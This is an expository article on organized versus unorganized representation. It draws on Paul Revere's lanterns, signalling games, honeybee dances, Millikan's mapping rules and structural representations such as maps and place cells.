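# Organized and unorganized representation: when similar signs stand for similar things

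## What organized and unorganized representations are

A representation, such as a word, a map, an animal's call or a pattern of brain activity, stands for something else. Many representations come in sets of alternatives, and the members of a set can be more or less similar. In an organized system of representation, similar signs stand for similar things. In an unorganized or "nominal" system, similarity between signs doesn't indicate similarity between the things they stand for. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology and mind, introduced the term "organization" for this property in 2017. He explained it with two lantern codes, one historical and one invented.

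The historical code dates from the start of the American Revolution. Paul Revere, who carried messages for the rebels, arranged it on 16 April 1775 for the steeple of the Old North Church in Boston. In *A Letter from Col. Paul Revere to the Corresponding Secretary*, he recalls agreeing with a Colonel Conant and some other gentlemen in Charlestown, across the river, that the steeple would show two lanterns if the British went out by water and one if they went by land. On the evening of 18 April, the sexton Robert Newman and the vestryman John Pulling climbed the steeple and held up two lanterns. According to Old North Illuminated (2022), which runs the historic site, this signaled that British troops were marching to Lexington and Concord.

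One lantern meant "by land" and two meant "by sea", but "by sea" is not more of anything than "by land". Nicholas Shea (2023), in *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure*, retells Godfrey-Smith's variation on the example, which imagines that the colonists used a lantern's brightness to show the size of the approaching army. In that code, two lanterns of nearly the same brightness stand for armies of nearly the same size.

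A vehicle is the physical item that does the representing, here a number of lanterns or a level of brightness, and its content is what it represents. A family is a set of alternative vehicles of which only one occurs at a time. Hanging one lantern rules out hanging two, and a lamp has only one brightness at any moment. The contents of Revere's family have to be given in a list with two entries, and a third lantern would mean nothing until somebody added an entry for it. The brightness code needs only one rule, such as a hundred soldiers for each candle's worth of light, and that rule covers every brightness in the family, including levels nobody has used yet.

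### The sender-receiver model

The lanterns were a stock example long before 2017. They come from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which set out to explain how words can have their meanings by convention when nobody ever agreed on them. W. V. Quine had argued that this made no sense, since conventions are agreements and people would have needed a language to make the first one. Lewis replied that a convention requires a coordination problem rather than an agreement. In a coordination problem, people mainly want their actions to fit together, and more than one combination of actions would work. One of his examples came from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where for some years the telephone exchange cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents fell into the habit that the original caller rang back while the other party waited. The opposite habit would have worked almost as well, but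 each resident kept to the existing one because everybody else did.

*Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, by Planer and Godfrey-Smith, describes signalling as a coordination problem between a sender and a receiver. The sender can see the state of the world but can only make signs, while the receiver can see only the signs but can act. The sender follows a rule that takes states to signs, and the receiver follows a rule that takes signs to acts. Together, the two rules determine which act the receiver performs in each state, and that pairing of act and state determines the payoff to both parties.

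In the philosophers' version the sexton is the sender and Revere is the receiver, who has to place the defences. (The real Revere set up the signal for others to read. The philosophers' casting follows Longfellow's poem of 1860.) Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, write the game out as a small table, in which each cell gives the sexton's payoff and then Revere's:

| | Revere prepares for land on one light, for sea on two | Revere prepares for sea on one light, for land on two |
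|---|---|---|
| Sexton shows one light for land, two for sea | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sexton shows one light for sea, two for land | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two cells in which each man gets 1 are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither man can do better by changing his own rule while the other keeps his. The famous code and its reverse have the same payoffs. There is also an equilibrium in which the signal is useless. If the sexton shows the same light whatever he sees, Revere does best to ignore it and choose the best all-purpose defence, and the sexton then gains nothing by making his signals more informative while Revere ignores them.

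Lewis assumed that his two parties are rational, want the same outcome, and have many beliefs about each other. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), Brian Skyrms replaced the rationality and shared knowledge with natural selection, under which pairs of rules that lead to good outcomes spread and the others die out. Organisms with little or no psychology can therefore reach the same equilibria. Skyrms then pointed out that any process that keeps successful habits and discards failures has a similar effect, including trial-and-error learning and the imitation of successful neighbours.

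The Philosophers' Magazine gives a version of the learning process with urns. The sexton has one urn for "land" and one for "sea", each holding balls marked with one or two lanterns, and he draws a ball to decide what to show. The colonists have an urn for each signal, with balls marked "land" and "sea", and they draw a ball to decide what to prepare for. Each side then puts its ball back, and adds another of the same type only if they succeeded. Behaviour is random at first, but for two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, one can prove that the players always end up with a working code. That code may well use two lanterns for land, since an early success with either pairing adds balls in its favour.

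In *Signs, Representation, Communication*, Godfrey-Smith names Skyrms's generalization of Lewis as a main inspiration for his own theory of signs. Skyrms's model does not require two reasoning people, so the sender and receiver can be two parts of one brain, or one animal at two times. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) also applies Lewis's notion of convention within the individual, arguing that people often develop conventions that coordinate their past and future selves. Planer and Godfrey-Smith are more cautious about brains, warning that a receiver is not simply everything downstream of a signal and that neurons do a good deal besides passing messages.

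Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, distinguish two kinds of content. The informational content of a sign is the probability of each state given that sign. If land and sea were equally likely beforehand, one lantern raises the probability of a land march from a half to 1. The functional content is the state that explains why sender and receiver keep using the sign as they do. A monkey's snake alarm may be false more often than not, so that the probability of a snake given the alarm is below a half. But the alarm was worth heeding because of the occasions when there really was a snake, so its functional content is "snake". (Neither definition determines whether the sign is a report or an order. As Lepore and Stone observe, one lantern could just as well mean "prepare the land defences".) Both definitions apply to each sign separately, and neither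 depends on how closely signs resemble one another.

The same is true of the payoffs, and this matters a great deal for organization. Showing this takes at least three signs, because two signs form only one pair, which leaves no other pair to compare it with. Planer and Godfrey-Smith supply the payoffs for an example with three states and three acts. The right act earns each party 5 in the first state, 2 in the second and 5 in the third. The second act is cautious and earns 1 even in the wrong state, while every other mistake earns nothing. We can treat the states as a small, a medium and a large army, all equally likely, and the signs as a dim, a medium and a bright lamp. A code that always produces the right act earns an average of 4. Without signals, the receiver can average at most 5/3.

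There are six ways to pair three lamps with three armies one to one. In two of them, brightness consistently increases or decreases with army size. In the other four, the lamp of medium brightness stands for the smallest or largest army. All six are equilibria with a payoff of exactly 4.

The result does not depend on these particular numbers. If f is the sender's rule and g is the receiver's, the act performed in state s is g(f(s)). Suppose the signs are shuffled by any permutation p. The sender now shows p(f(s)) instead of f(s), and the receiver applies p⁻¹ before its old rule. The act performed in state s is then g(p⁻¹(p(f(s)))) = g(f(s)), so every state leads to the same act and payoff as before. In the basic model, a scrambled code, which has the same vehicles and contents as an organized one but pairs them without regard to similarity, therefore does exactly as well.

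### Calls, dances and sentences

Animals use both kinds of system. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, snakes and leopards, which direct listeners to look up, look down or climb. Shea treats this as a nominal system because the calls aren't related to one another in any systematic way that reflects what they represent. He illustrates this with a point he credits to Elisabeth Camp, that the monkeys could just as well have had one call or thirteen, each with its own mechanism.

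A honeybee that has found nectar performs a waggle dance in the hive. More waggles mean the nectar is farther away, and the angle of the dance gives its direction. Similar dances send the other bees to similar places, and one mechanism handles every dance.

Language is harder to classify because some levels of it are more organized than others. "Pam" sounds more like "Sam" than like "Zadie", but nobody concludes that Pam is more like Sam than like Zadie. With names, all that matters is whether two names are the same or different. The sentences "Layla runs" and "Layla sleeps", however, resemble each other because they share a word, and their meanings are similar because that word makes both about Layla. This similarity comes from shared parts, whereas a lamp's brightness has no parts that mean anything. Words may be somewhat organized too. Planer and Godfrey-Smith classify them that way because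 nouns have more parts in common with other nouns than with verbs.

### Two senses of "arbitrary"

People often describe signs as arbitrary, but the word is ambiguous. Sometimes it means that convention fixes what the sign stands for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes conventions as "up to us", settled neither by human nor by non-human nature, and Quine, in his foreword to Lewis's book, speaks of "a certain indifference", since the syllable "big" could have meant "small" for all we care. An unorganized system is arbitrary in a different sense, which is that you can't learn anything about a sign's content from its likeness to other signs.

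The brightness code is arbitrary only in the conventional sense. The colonists could have let a dim lamp stand for a large army, used colour instead, or let each candle stand for two hundred soldiers. But once they have picked a rule, they can't choose the meaning of each lamp separately, and the watcher can learn something from how similar two lamps are. Revere's actual lanterns are arbitrary in both senses.

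The bees' dance is organized, and Lepore and Stone think that it might have evolved differently. Yet they deny that it is a convention in Lewis's sense, because an individual bee probably has no other rule that it could follow. So you cannot tell whether a code is organized from whether it is conventional or inborn. Signs in an organized code also do not have to look like their objects. A bright lamp looks nothing like a large army, but lamps of similar brightness stand for armies of similar size.

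### What the lanterns leave unsettled

It is still unclear exactly what makes a system organized. Matching similar signs to similar contents may not be enough. Planer and Godfrey-Smith imagine animals that call louder when they are more agitated, and so call louder for closer threats. The listeners attend only to whether there is a call, so nobody uses the pattern. Shea worries about patterns that arise by accident, when each sign gets its content separately and the results happen to line up.

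A long enough list could assign the same armies to the same lamps as the rule does, which raises the question of whether the two systems would differ in what they represent. Shea holds that the rule is the correct way to state the contents of an organized family, so similarity belongs in the account of what the signs mean. The question matters less to Planer and Godfrey-Smith, who follow Lewis in holding that nothing about meaning remains to be explained once one has described the policies of sender and receiver, what those policies achieve and why they exist.

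In the basic model, organized codes have no advantage over other perfect codes, which makes it puzzling that they exist. With three states, two of the six perfect codes are in order, but with ten states, only two of the 3,628,800 are. If all perfect codes were equally good and equally easy to arrive at, an orderly system like the bee dance would be very unlikely to arise. Either organized codes have advantages that the basic model leaves out, or something about how bodies and brains are built makes them easier to arrive at.

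## How organization is defined, and which similarities count

Any two signs are alike in some respect. Two lanterns in a steeple may be similar in brightness, height above the street or age, but in most codes these similarities mean nothing. A definition of organization therefore has to specify which similarities count and why.

### From examples to definitions

The term first appeared in print in *Senders, Receivers, and Symbolic Artifacts* (2017), a paper on using a theory of signs in fields like archaeology, which Godfrey-Smith had presented in Sydney in 2016. As Shea points out, that paper doesn't explicitly define organization. *Primates, Cephalopods, and the Evolution of Communication* (2018), a chapter drafted in June 2015, is more explicit. There, Godfrey-Smith calls signs nominal if they have no significant parts and no "natural relation" between one sign and another plays a communicative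 role. In an organized system, some natural relation does play that role. For example, the relation "brighter than" among lamps can map to the relation "larger than" among armies. Revere's two signals also stand in a natural relation, since two lanterns are more than one, but neither the sexton nor the watcher uses that relation.

The word "natural" is there because logicians often treat a relation as just a set of ordered pairs. By that standard, any list of pairs, however haphazard, is a relation. Godfrey-Smith admits that the word is problematic but says it is the best he has for now.

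Planer and Godfrey-Smith do not use the word "similarity" in their definition, which instead depends on how signs are used. In an organized system, some relation among the signs plays a communicative role, so both sender and receiver must use that relation. If monkeys call louder when predators are closer but listeners ignore the loudness, the system is nominal. It would become organized if listeners began to respond differently to louder calls, even if the calls stayed the same.

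This two-sided test comes from the sender-receiver model. Godfrey-Smith applies a similar test to combinations of signs. In his view, combinatorial communication needs both senders that build the structure and receivers that are sensitive to it. The biologists Martin Moynihan and Arcadio Rodaniche counted about 31 ritualized skin patterns in Caribbean reef squid, and argued in 1982 that the squid have a visual language with a syntax. Godfrey-Smith doubts this because the squid seem to have far fewer responses than displays. Baboons have the opposite imbalance. A listener that hears a low-ranking baboon threaten and a high-ranking one scream can work out that their ranks have shifted, but no baboon produced that combination as a sign.

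Shea calls a family of signs organized if and only if one systematic function, specified for the whole family, gives each member its content and makes similar vehicles represent similar contents. He says the function must be understood "intensionally", as a rule rather than just the list of pairs it generates. Only the rule makes the number of waggles relevant to what each bee dance means. Shea mentions two further requirements that Planer and Godfrey-Smith place on signalling, but he neither lists nor adopts them. One is presumably that receivers must use the relation.

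Whether Shea's definition counts the calls as organized when monkeys ignore loudness depends on the kind of content. The calls differ in informational content, since a louder call makes it more likely that the predator is close, and a single rule may cover the whole family. The calls would then be organized even though nobody listens for loudness. But they all have the same functional content, "predator", so loudness has no differences in content to match, and by that standard the calls would not be organized. Shea's other remarks favour the second answer. He allows a similarity between vehicles to be part of a processing structure only if it makes a causal difference. For instance, how closely two brain cells fire in synchrony is irrelevant unless something downstream can detect it. So he would probably agree with Planer and Godfrey-Smith about the monkeys, although his reason would depend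 on a theory of content that his paper leaves open.

The definitions also differ over what kind of relation counts. "Louder than" is an ordering, and a code can preserve an ordering while losing similarity. If calls of 60, 61 and 62 decibels meant predators at 100, 99 and 5 metres, a louder call would always mean a closer predator, but the two loudest calls would sound almost the same and require very different responses. Similarity can also exist without an ordering. The angle of a bee's dance is a position on a circle, where no direction comes first or last, but similar angles still send bees in similar directions. Shea restricts himself to similarity because it covers the standard examples, though he allows that other relations might qualify. Planer and Godfrey-Smith's definition is already broader because it refers to "some relation".

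Neither definition requires the vehicles to vary smoothly. Philosophers often call families like the brightness code "analogue", and some reserve that word for vehicles that are continuous, or for families with a third vehicle between any two. Waggle counts meet neither condition, since there is no count between three and four, but Shea still classes the dance as organized.

### Nine kinds of sign system

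Organization comes in degrees, and signs can also differ in whether they have parts. Planer and Godfrey-Smith treat these as separate matters and combine them in a table with nine cells.

The columns describe how much the relations among signs matter. In a nominal system they don't matter. In an organized system some relation matters, but the match may be rough. In an encoded system a precise rule governs the form of the signs. For example, an alarm call might have a loudness of 110 − N decibels for a threat N metres away. A leopard at 30 metres would prompt a call of 80 decibels, and a leopard at 31 metres one of 79.

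The rows describe the parts of the signs. Atomic signs share no parts. Composite signs share parts, but the order of the parts makes no difference. In combinatorial signs, the order also matters. Whether order matters depends on the receiver. If every sign is a string of a's and b's but the receiver attends only to the ratio of a's to b's, then "aab" and "baa" work as the same sign, and the system is composite.

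| | Nominal | Organized | Encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | Many animal alarm calls | Alarm calls whose loudness roughly follows the predator's distance | Alarm calls whose loudness gives the distance exactly |
| Composite | Birdsong in which listeners notice only whether the species' typical syllables are present | Birdsong in which listeners notice only how complex the song is; early stages of the bee dance | The present bee dance |
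| Combinatorial | A few gesture sequences of great apes | Human words; the code that pairs DNA triplets with amino acids | Human sentences; genes |

Some of these examples are hypothetical, and Planer and Godfrey-Smith expect many real systems to fit their cells only approximately. In the atomic row, the same monkeys could move from one cell to the next if listeners began to notice loudness, and callers and listeners then refined the match between loudness and what it stands for until it followed a rule. In the composite row, songs share syllables. A listener that only checks for the right syllables uses no relation between songs, while a listener that prefers complex songs does. In the combinatorial row, a few ape gesture sequences have effects that the separate gestures lack and that depend on their order, but nothing about one sequence helps to interpret another. In sentences, a rule assigns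 a role to each word and its position.

Planer and Godfrey-Smith reserve the word "syntax" for signs that are both combinatorial and encoded. Binary numerals are their model case. In "101", the digits from right to left stand for one 1, no 2s and one 4, which makes 5. If somebody reassigned the numerals to numbers at random, the order of the digits would still distinguish "101" from "110". But no rule would connect a digit's position with what it contributes, so the system would no longer have syntax. If readers then treated all numerals with the same number of 1s as equivalent, the system would become merely composite, and the eight three-digit numerals would provide only four distinct signs.

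Binary numerals also show that a precise rule doesn't guarantee that signs that look alike have similar meanings. The numerals for 7 and 8, "0111" and "1000", differ in every digit although the numbers are neighbours. "0000" and "1000" differ in only one digit, but they stand for 0 and 8. To see the order in this code, one has to weight each digit by its position, as a reader does, rather than count matching digits. The similarities that count therefore depend on how the signs are read.

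### Is the bee dance encoded or merely organized?

Planer and Godfrey-Smith put the present-day bee dance in the composite, encoded cell, whereas Shea calls it merely organized. "Encoded" means that the rule is precise, while Shea's "merely" means that the signs lack meaningful parts. A system can therefore be both encoded and merely organized, as the imaginary call of 110 − N decibels is.

Shea has no separate category for rough systems, and he doesn't seem strict about precision. When he describes brain cells that represent a number of objects by their firing rate, he treats the rate as strictly proportional to the number, while noting that the real relation is probably not quite a straight line. For Planer and Godfrey-Smith, precision marks a stage of evolution, since they place the early dance in the organized column and the present one in the encoded column. Precision also affects what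 counts as a mistake. A bee that performs a four-waggle dance for nectar at 430 metres has made an error of 30 metres if the dance means exactly 400 metres, but no error if it means only "fairly far".

The real disagreement is about whether a dance has meaningful parts. In their table, Planer and Godfrey-Smith classify dances as having shared parts whose order doesn't matter. The table doesn't identify the parts, but single waggles would fit, because a four-waggle dance is a three-waggle dance with one more waggle. Shea holds that a dance has no meaningful parts and that the number of waggles is a property of the whole dance, much as brightness is a property of a whole lamp.

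The direction and distance components of a bee dance are another candidate for parts. Thom Scott-Phillips, who studies the evolution of communication, proposed that the effect of a dance is just the sum of the effects of its parts. Godfrey-Smith replies that this would require dances with a definite direction and no definite duration, and dances with a definite duration and no direction. If bees can't separate the two, angle and duration are more like the subject and verb of a sentence, neither of which achieves anything alone. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks that each dimension makes a complete claim by itself, so a dance would resemble two statements joined by "and". The number of waggles indicates that there is nectar at a certain distance, whatever the angle, while "is tall" isn't a claim without a subject.

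Whether dances have meaningful parts matters because the dance is the standard example of organization without parts. If they do, some of the benefits that philosophers credit to organization might come from recombining those parts, as they do in language. The clear examples of organization without parts would then be lamp brightness, call loudness and the firing rate of a single brain cell.

### Why "some relation is preserved" is too weak

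The philosopher Ruth Millikan made a correspondence between signs and the world part of her theory of representation long before Godfrey-Smith wrote about organization. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on her work, explain the idea with beavers. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and the others flee to safety. Slaps persist because they helped earlier beavers escape, which they could do only when there was danger. The fleeing beavers also needed oxygen, but Millikan holds that the slap represents danger and not oxygen because the time and place of slaps vary with the time and place of danger, and not with anything about oxygen. She calls this kind of correspondence, in which changes in the sign correspond to changes in what it represents, a mapping rule, and she holds that every representation belongs to a system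 with one.

Millikan describes the correspondence with the mathematical term "isomorphism". In the simplest sense, an isomorphism is any one-to-one pairing of two sets. Shea illustrates how weak this condition is with a children's music class to which each parent has brought one child. Pairing each child with its own parent is an isomorphism, but so is pairing the children with the adults at random, one to one. With four children and four adults there are 24 such pairings, and mathematically they are all equally good. This is true of the one-to-one pairings between any two sets of equal size.

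Mathematicians usually also require the pairing to preserve some structure. Let f be an operation on the signs, such as adding one waggle, and let g be an operation on the things represented. A pairing I preserves the structure if I(f(x)) = g(I(x)) for every sign x to which f applies. This means that changing the sign and then looking up its content gives the same result as looking up the content and then changing that. The condition is demanding if both f and g are specified in advance, but if only f is specified, one can always satisfy it by defining g(y) = I(f(I⁻¹(y))). This g finds the sign for y, applies f to it, and returns the content of the resulting sign.

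Shea makes the point with two imaginary codes for the distance of nectar. He calls them I and I*:

| Waggles | Distance under I | Distance under I* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

(Real bees do the reverse of I and waggle more for nectar that is farther away, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

Code I follows a short rule that divides 300 metres by the number of waggles, so one more waggle always means a shorter distance. Under I*, adding waggles one at a time takes the distance from 75 metres up to 300, down to 60, up to 150 and down to 100. No ordinary relation between distances behaves like that, but the formula still supplies an operation on distances that matches "one more waggle". Two waggles mean 300 metres and three mean 60, so the operation takes 300 to 60. In the same way, it takes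 60 to 150. It is a valid mathematical function, and I* preserves it.

All 120 one-to-one pairings of the five dances with these five distances preserve some relation, so a definition that required only this would count every scrambled code as organized. Similar dances do stand for more similar distances under I than under I*. Dances that differ by one waggle stand for distances that are 60 metres apart on average under I and about 151 metres apart under I*. Even under I the steps are uneven, since going from one waggle to two changes the distance by 150 metres and going from four to five changes it by only 15.

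I* could still be a working code. If watching bees flew the distances in its column, and dancing bees reliably danced to match, the dances would lead to nectar. Shea concludes that I* would then give the contents of the dances, and that it would serve the watching bees just as well as I if it were equally reliable. Millikan accepts such cases. She allows the functions behind an isomorphism to be "as bizarre, as gruelike, as you please". ("Grue" is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.)

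According to Shea, this does not refute Millikan's theory, because the signs never got their content from the isomorphism. The bees succeeded because nectar was at a certain distance when a bee danced a certain way, and the others flew there. Those facts settle the contents, and it then follows trivially that an isomorphism exists. Ryder and colleagues describe his criticism as a friendly amendment.

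On Shea's account, I is distinctive because it connects natural relations on both sides, the number of waggles and the distance flown. Godfrey-Smith found the word "natural" problematic, and Shea's 2013 paper gives no general definition of it. The paper does say when a correspondence between natural relations is useful to a receiver. The receiver must be able to detect the relation among the signs and respond to it, and the matching things in the world must affect whether the receiver's behaviour succeeds. These conditions are easier to check than naturalness in the abstract. A bee can plausibly fly farther in response to more waggles, but it is much less plausible that a bee has a simple way to detect whatever would put the dances of I* in order of distance.

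### What makes a rule systematic

Shea's later definition relies on a "systematic function" and does not mention natural relations. Mathematically, that condition is also easy to meet, because a polynomial of degree four can pass through any five points. A single formula therefore fits I* as well, though it gives a distance of minus 1,825 metres for a sixth waggle. So the existence of a formula can't be what makes a code organized.

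Shea can answer by looking at how the system works. In his account of the dance, differences in the number of waggles cause differences in how far the bees fly, and one mechanism produces the whole range of responses. The rule is systematic because it describes that mechanism. A bee with five separate mechanisms, one for each dance, might fly exactly the distances in column I, but Shea would not call its dances organized, because the pattern would be an accident.

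It is harder to say how Planer and Godfrey-Smith would classify the bee with five mechanisms. Outwardly, it follows the same policy as a bee with one mechanism, and more waggles always go with shorter flights. But Planer and Godfrey-Smith also treat the reasons a policy exists as relevant to meaning. If evolution fixed each response separately, the relation between the dances played no part in why the policy exists, which suggests that the system is nominal. But the system is organized if "playing a communicative role" only means that the receiver's behaviour varies in step with the relation.

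A definition of organization can't require the receiver to compare signs. As Shea points out, a watching bee reacts to the waggles in a single dance and never considers two dances together. If comparison were required, the bee dance would not count as organized, and neither would most systems of lamps or alarm calls. The relation between signs must play its role through the receiver's rule for single signs, which takes account of where each sign lies on a scale.

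Looking at the mechanism does not remove every doubt about which rule a system follows. Bees have only ever performed a finite number of dances, and many different rules fit all of them. *Simplicity and elegance in Millikan’s account of productivity* discusses a version of this worry that the philosopher Manolo Martínez raised against Millikan, and compares it to Saul Kripke's argument about following rules. Kripke observed that all the sums a person has ever done fit addition, but also fit other functions that would give different answers to later sums. The paper replies that simplicity and elegance help us choose the right mapping function, and that the function only describes the features that determine a sign's content. On this view, an elegant formula is a good guide to how the bees work, but it doesn't give the dances their meaning.

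### Does every sign vary with its time and place?

Millikan's theory raises the opposite problem for the distinction, because it leaves few signs unorganized. She argues that an alarm call means something like "danger here, now", not just "danger". A call at noon by the river means danger at noon by the river, and the same call an hour later means danger an hour later. Calls made at similar times and places thus represent dangers at similar times and places, and one simple rule covers them all. Even Revere's lanterns work this way. Two lanterns on 18 April meant that the British were going by water that night, and the same two lanterns a week later would have meant that they were going by water on that later night.

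Planer and Godfrey-Smith concede that time and place often contribute to what a sign means, and that this challenges the nominal category. It doesn't challenge the atomic category, because the time of a call isn't one of its physical parts. They defend the nominal category by arguing that receivers get this content "for free". An animal that takes cover whenever it hears an alarm call will respond to danger at the right time without any rule for interpreting times. They contrast this with an imaginary call that means danger at the same time next week, and with a mating call that invites the listener to mate with the individual two places to the caller's right. A listener would need a further rule to use either of those calls.

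This defence is reasonable, but it changes what the nominal category contains. A system now counts as nominal if receivers need no nontrivial rule to exploit the relations among its signs, even if those relations affect what the signs mean. Godfrey-Smith suggests a different response in his earlier chapter. He thinks Millikan's claim is probably not true of all sign systems, but if it is, one could call the simplest systems minimally organized and distinguish them from richer ones.

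Shea replies that time and place are not varying aspects of the vehicle in the way that a sentence's subject and predicate are, though for lack of space he doesn't give his reasons. He adds that watching bees are not sensitive to the interval between two dances, so the interval carries no content. This is a good argument against treating the interval as a sign in its own right. It is weaker against the claim that the dances are organized in time, because watching bees don't compare the waggles of two dances either, and Shea still counts the dances as organized by their waggles. His case therefore depends on the claim that the time of a dance is not a property of the vehicle.

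Shea also notes that a single representation can have some properties whose similarities matter to its meaning and others for which only "same or different" matters. This suggests a partial solution, which is to classify a code one property at a time. Revere's lanterns would then be minimally organized with respect to the night on which they hang and unorganized with respect to their number.

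## How organized representations differ from maps and other structural representations

Philosophers sometimes describe the bee dance as a kind of map. Both depend on a match between relations. Points that are close together on a map stand for places that are close together, much as similar dances stand for similar distances. But a map shows many places at once, while a dance indicates only one, and Shea thinks this difference puts them in separate categories.

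### Structural correspondence

The match between relations has a standard definition, which the philosopher Marc Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, takes from earlier work by Shea. Take a set of vehicles v₁, v₂ and so on, a relation V that can hold between vehicles, and a relation H that can hold between things in the world. There is a structural correspondence if some function f maps the vehicles onto the things and meets this condition for every pair of vehicles:

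V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

The arrow means "if and only if", so V holds between two vehicles exactly when H holds between the things that f assigns to them.

On a map where one centimetre stands for two kilometres, the dots for Boston and Lexington, which are about 17 km apart, are 8.5 cm apart. The dots for Boston and Concord, about 26 km apart, are 13 cm apart, and those for Lexington and Concord, about 10 km apart, are 5 cm apart. Let V be "less than 10 cm apart" and H be "less than 20 km apart". V holds between the dots for every pair except Boston and Concord, and H holds between the same pairs of towns, so the map meets the definition. If a printer swapped the labels for Boston and Lexington, the dots labelled "Boston" and "Concord" would be only 5 cm apart while the towns were still 26 km apart, so the correspondence would fail.

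The three names can be put on the three dots in six ways, two of which preserve this relation. One is correct, and the other swaps Boston with Concord, leaving Lexington in the middle. A traveller needs the exact distances to rule out the second, and even those might fit three other towns. Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, point out that a coarse map of one small town may fit many other towns, or even the floor plan of an office. Structural resemblance therefore doesn't determine what a map represents, and the user also has to know which town the map is for.

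Once the user knows that, the map allows surrogative reasoning, which is Swoyer's (1991) term in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* for reasoning about a representation to draw conclusions about what it represents. A traveller can measure 13 cm on it with a ruler and conclude that Concord is 26 km from Boston without leaving home.

The brightness code meets the same definition, because one lamp is brighter than another exactly when the army it stands for is larger. Structural correspondence therefore can't distinguish a map from an organized code. The definition doesn't require the vehicles to occur together or anybody to use the relation between them.

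### Why a bee dance is not a map

Shea defines a structural representation as a complex representation in which a relation between vehicles represents a relation between the things those vehicles represent. The gap between two dots on a map is itself a sign, because it represents the distance between two towns. A map can show the wrong distance even if every dot has the right name.

Suppose one bee performs a four-waggle dance and another performs a seven-waggle dance, which stands for nectar that is farther away. Each follower reacts to a single dance, so nothing it does depends on the difference between the two. Shea concludes that the relation between the two dances has no content. The dances are organized, but they aren't structural representations.

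This argument depends on how bees behave, and Shea adds that it applies to the dance "as the case is standardly described". If a bee followed two dances and flew to the nearer patch, the difference between the dances would affect its behavior, and the pair might then count as a structural representation. The argument is easier to make for a lamp in a steeple, because a single signal can't contain the relation between two brightnesses.

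Shea contrasts the dance with place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus (a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation) that fire when an animal is at a particular location. Place cells also fire "offline", when the animal isn't visiting those locations, in chains that correspond to possible routes. Suppose one cell stands for a nest and another for a nearby junction. When the first cell activates the second during planning, Shea takes the activation to represent that the junction is near the nest. If the brain compares several chains and picks the shortest one from start to goal, it has picked the shortest route.

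In this case, the relation between vehicles affects what happens next, because a longer chain leads to a different choice. Shea identifies the structural representation with the chain of firing, not with the permanent connections between the cells that make the chain possible. He notes that there are many proposals about how brains use these cells to find routes, some involving activity across the whole array at once. In his replies to critics in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, he again classifies the cognitive map of space as a structural representation.

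Sentences also have meaningful parts, but Shea does not think this makes them structural representations. On a contour map, the closeness of the lines already represents steepness, so the mapmaker can't use it to represent something unrelated. Combining a subject with a predicate places much weaker limits on what the result can represent. A commentary on his book, *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, questions why he defines structural representation this way when the literature contains several notions of it.

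### Artiga's five definitions

Artiga distinguishes five of these notions, which he labels DEF1 to DEF5. All of them require a structural correspondence that helps to explain how a system performs some task. They become stricter from DEF1 to DEF5, and he gives a mechanism that meets each one:

| Definition | What it requires | Mechanism that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| DEF1 | The system uses the individual vehicles | A cricket's ultrasound cell |
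| DEF2 | The system also uses the relation between vehicles | Associative learning in bees |
| DEF3 | Some component of the system also responds to that relation | Binding by synchrony |
| DEF4 | The system also performs various mathematical operations on the vehicles | Template matching |
| DEF5 | The system also works offline | The rat's cognitive map |

The cricket's cell shows how easy DEF1 is to satisfy. Many bats find their prey with ultrasound, and some insects have evolved hearing organs that are sensitive to it. In Artiga's simplified example, a cell in the cricket's hearing organ is either on or off. It fires 50 times as fast when it is on, and the ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise. V can then be the relation "fires 50 times as fast as", and H the relation "has 20,000 times the frequency of". The cricket escapes from bats because the cell is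 on when there is ultrasound and off when there isn't. This is enough to satisfy DEF1, and almost any working detector would satisfy it in the same way.

Artiga thinks DEF1 describes poorly how people use maps. If travellers used only the match between dots and towns, a map would be no more useful than a list of names. Travellers also use the distances between the dots, which is why DEF2 requires the system to use the relation between the vehicles as well as the vehicles themselves.

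### Testing whether a system uses a relation

In *Structural representations*, Artiga adapts a test from Shea and from Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017). The test is to weaken the match between the relations V and H without changing what each vehicle stands for. If the system then performs worse, this is evidence that it was using the match.

The map of three towns passes this test. Suppose the printer moves Lexington's dot and label to the far side of Boston. The dot still stands for Lexington, but a traveller who relies on the map will set off in the wrong direction.

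Gładziejewski and Miłkowski base their version of the test on an interventionist theory of causation, according to which X causes Y if changing only X would change Y in some circumstances. Here, X is how closely the structure of the representation resembles that of its target, and Y is how well the system performs its task. They imagine distorting the links between a rat's place cells after the rat has learned a maze. The rat should then find food less often, in proportion to the distortion.

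One might object that only the rat's brain has changed, so the resemblance itself causes nothing. They reply that a change in the brain determines what the rat does, but not whether it succeeds. If somebody rebuilt the maze to fit the distorted map, the rat would find the food as easily as before. They also accept that more resemblance is not always better, because a very detailed map takes too much time and effort to use.

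The cricket's cell fails the test. If a drug made the cell fire 100 times as fast when on as when off, instead of 50 times, the relation between the two states would change, but each state would still go with the same sounds, and the cricket would escape just as often.

A graded light detector also fails to be a structural representation, although it has many more states. Suppose that a cell fires 10, 20 or 30 times a second in dim, medium or bright light, and that these rates make the pupil narrow by 1, 2 or 3 mm. If the rates for dim and medium light were swapped, and the pupil's responses to those rates were swapped too, dim light would still narrow the pupil by 1 mm and medium light by 2 mm, so the eye would work as well as before. Artiga's explanation is that a list could describe the whole system without mentioning any relation between firing rates. Each entry would give a firing rate,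 the light that causes it and its effect. A list that treated each dot on a map separately could not explain how a traveller uses the map, because the route depends on at least two dots and the distance between them.

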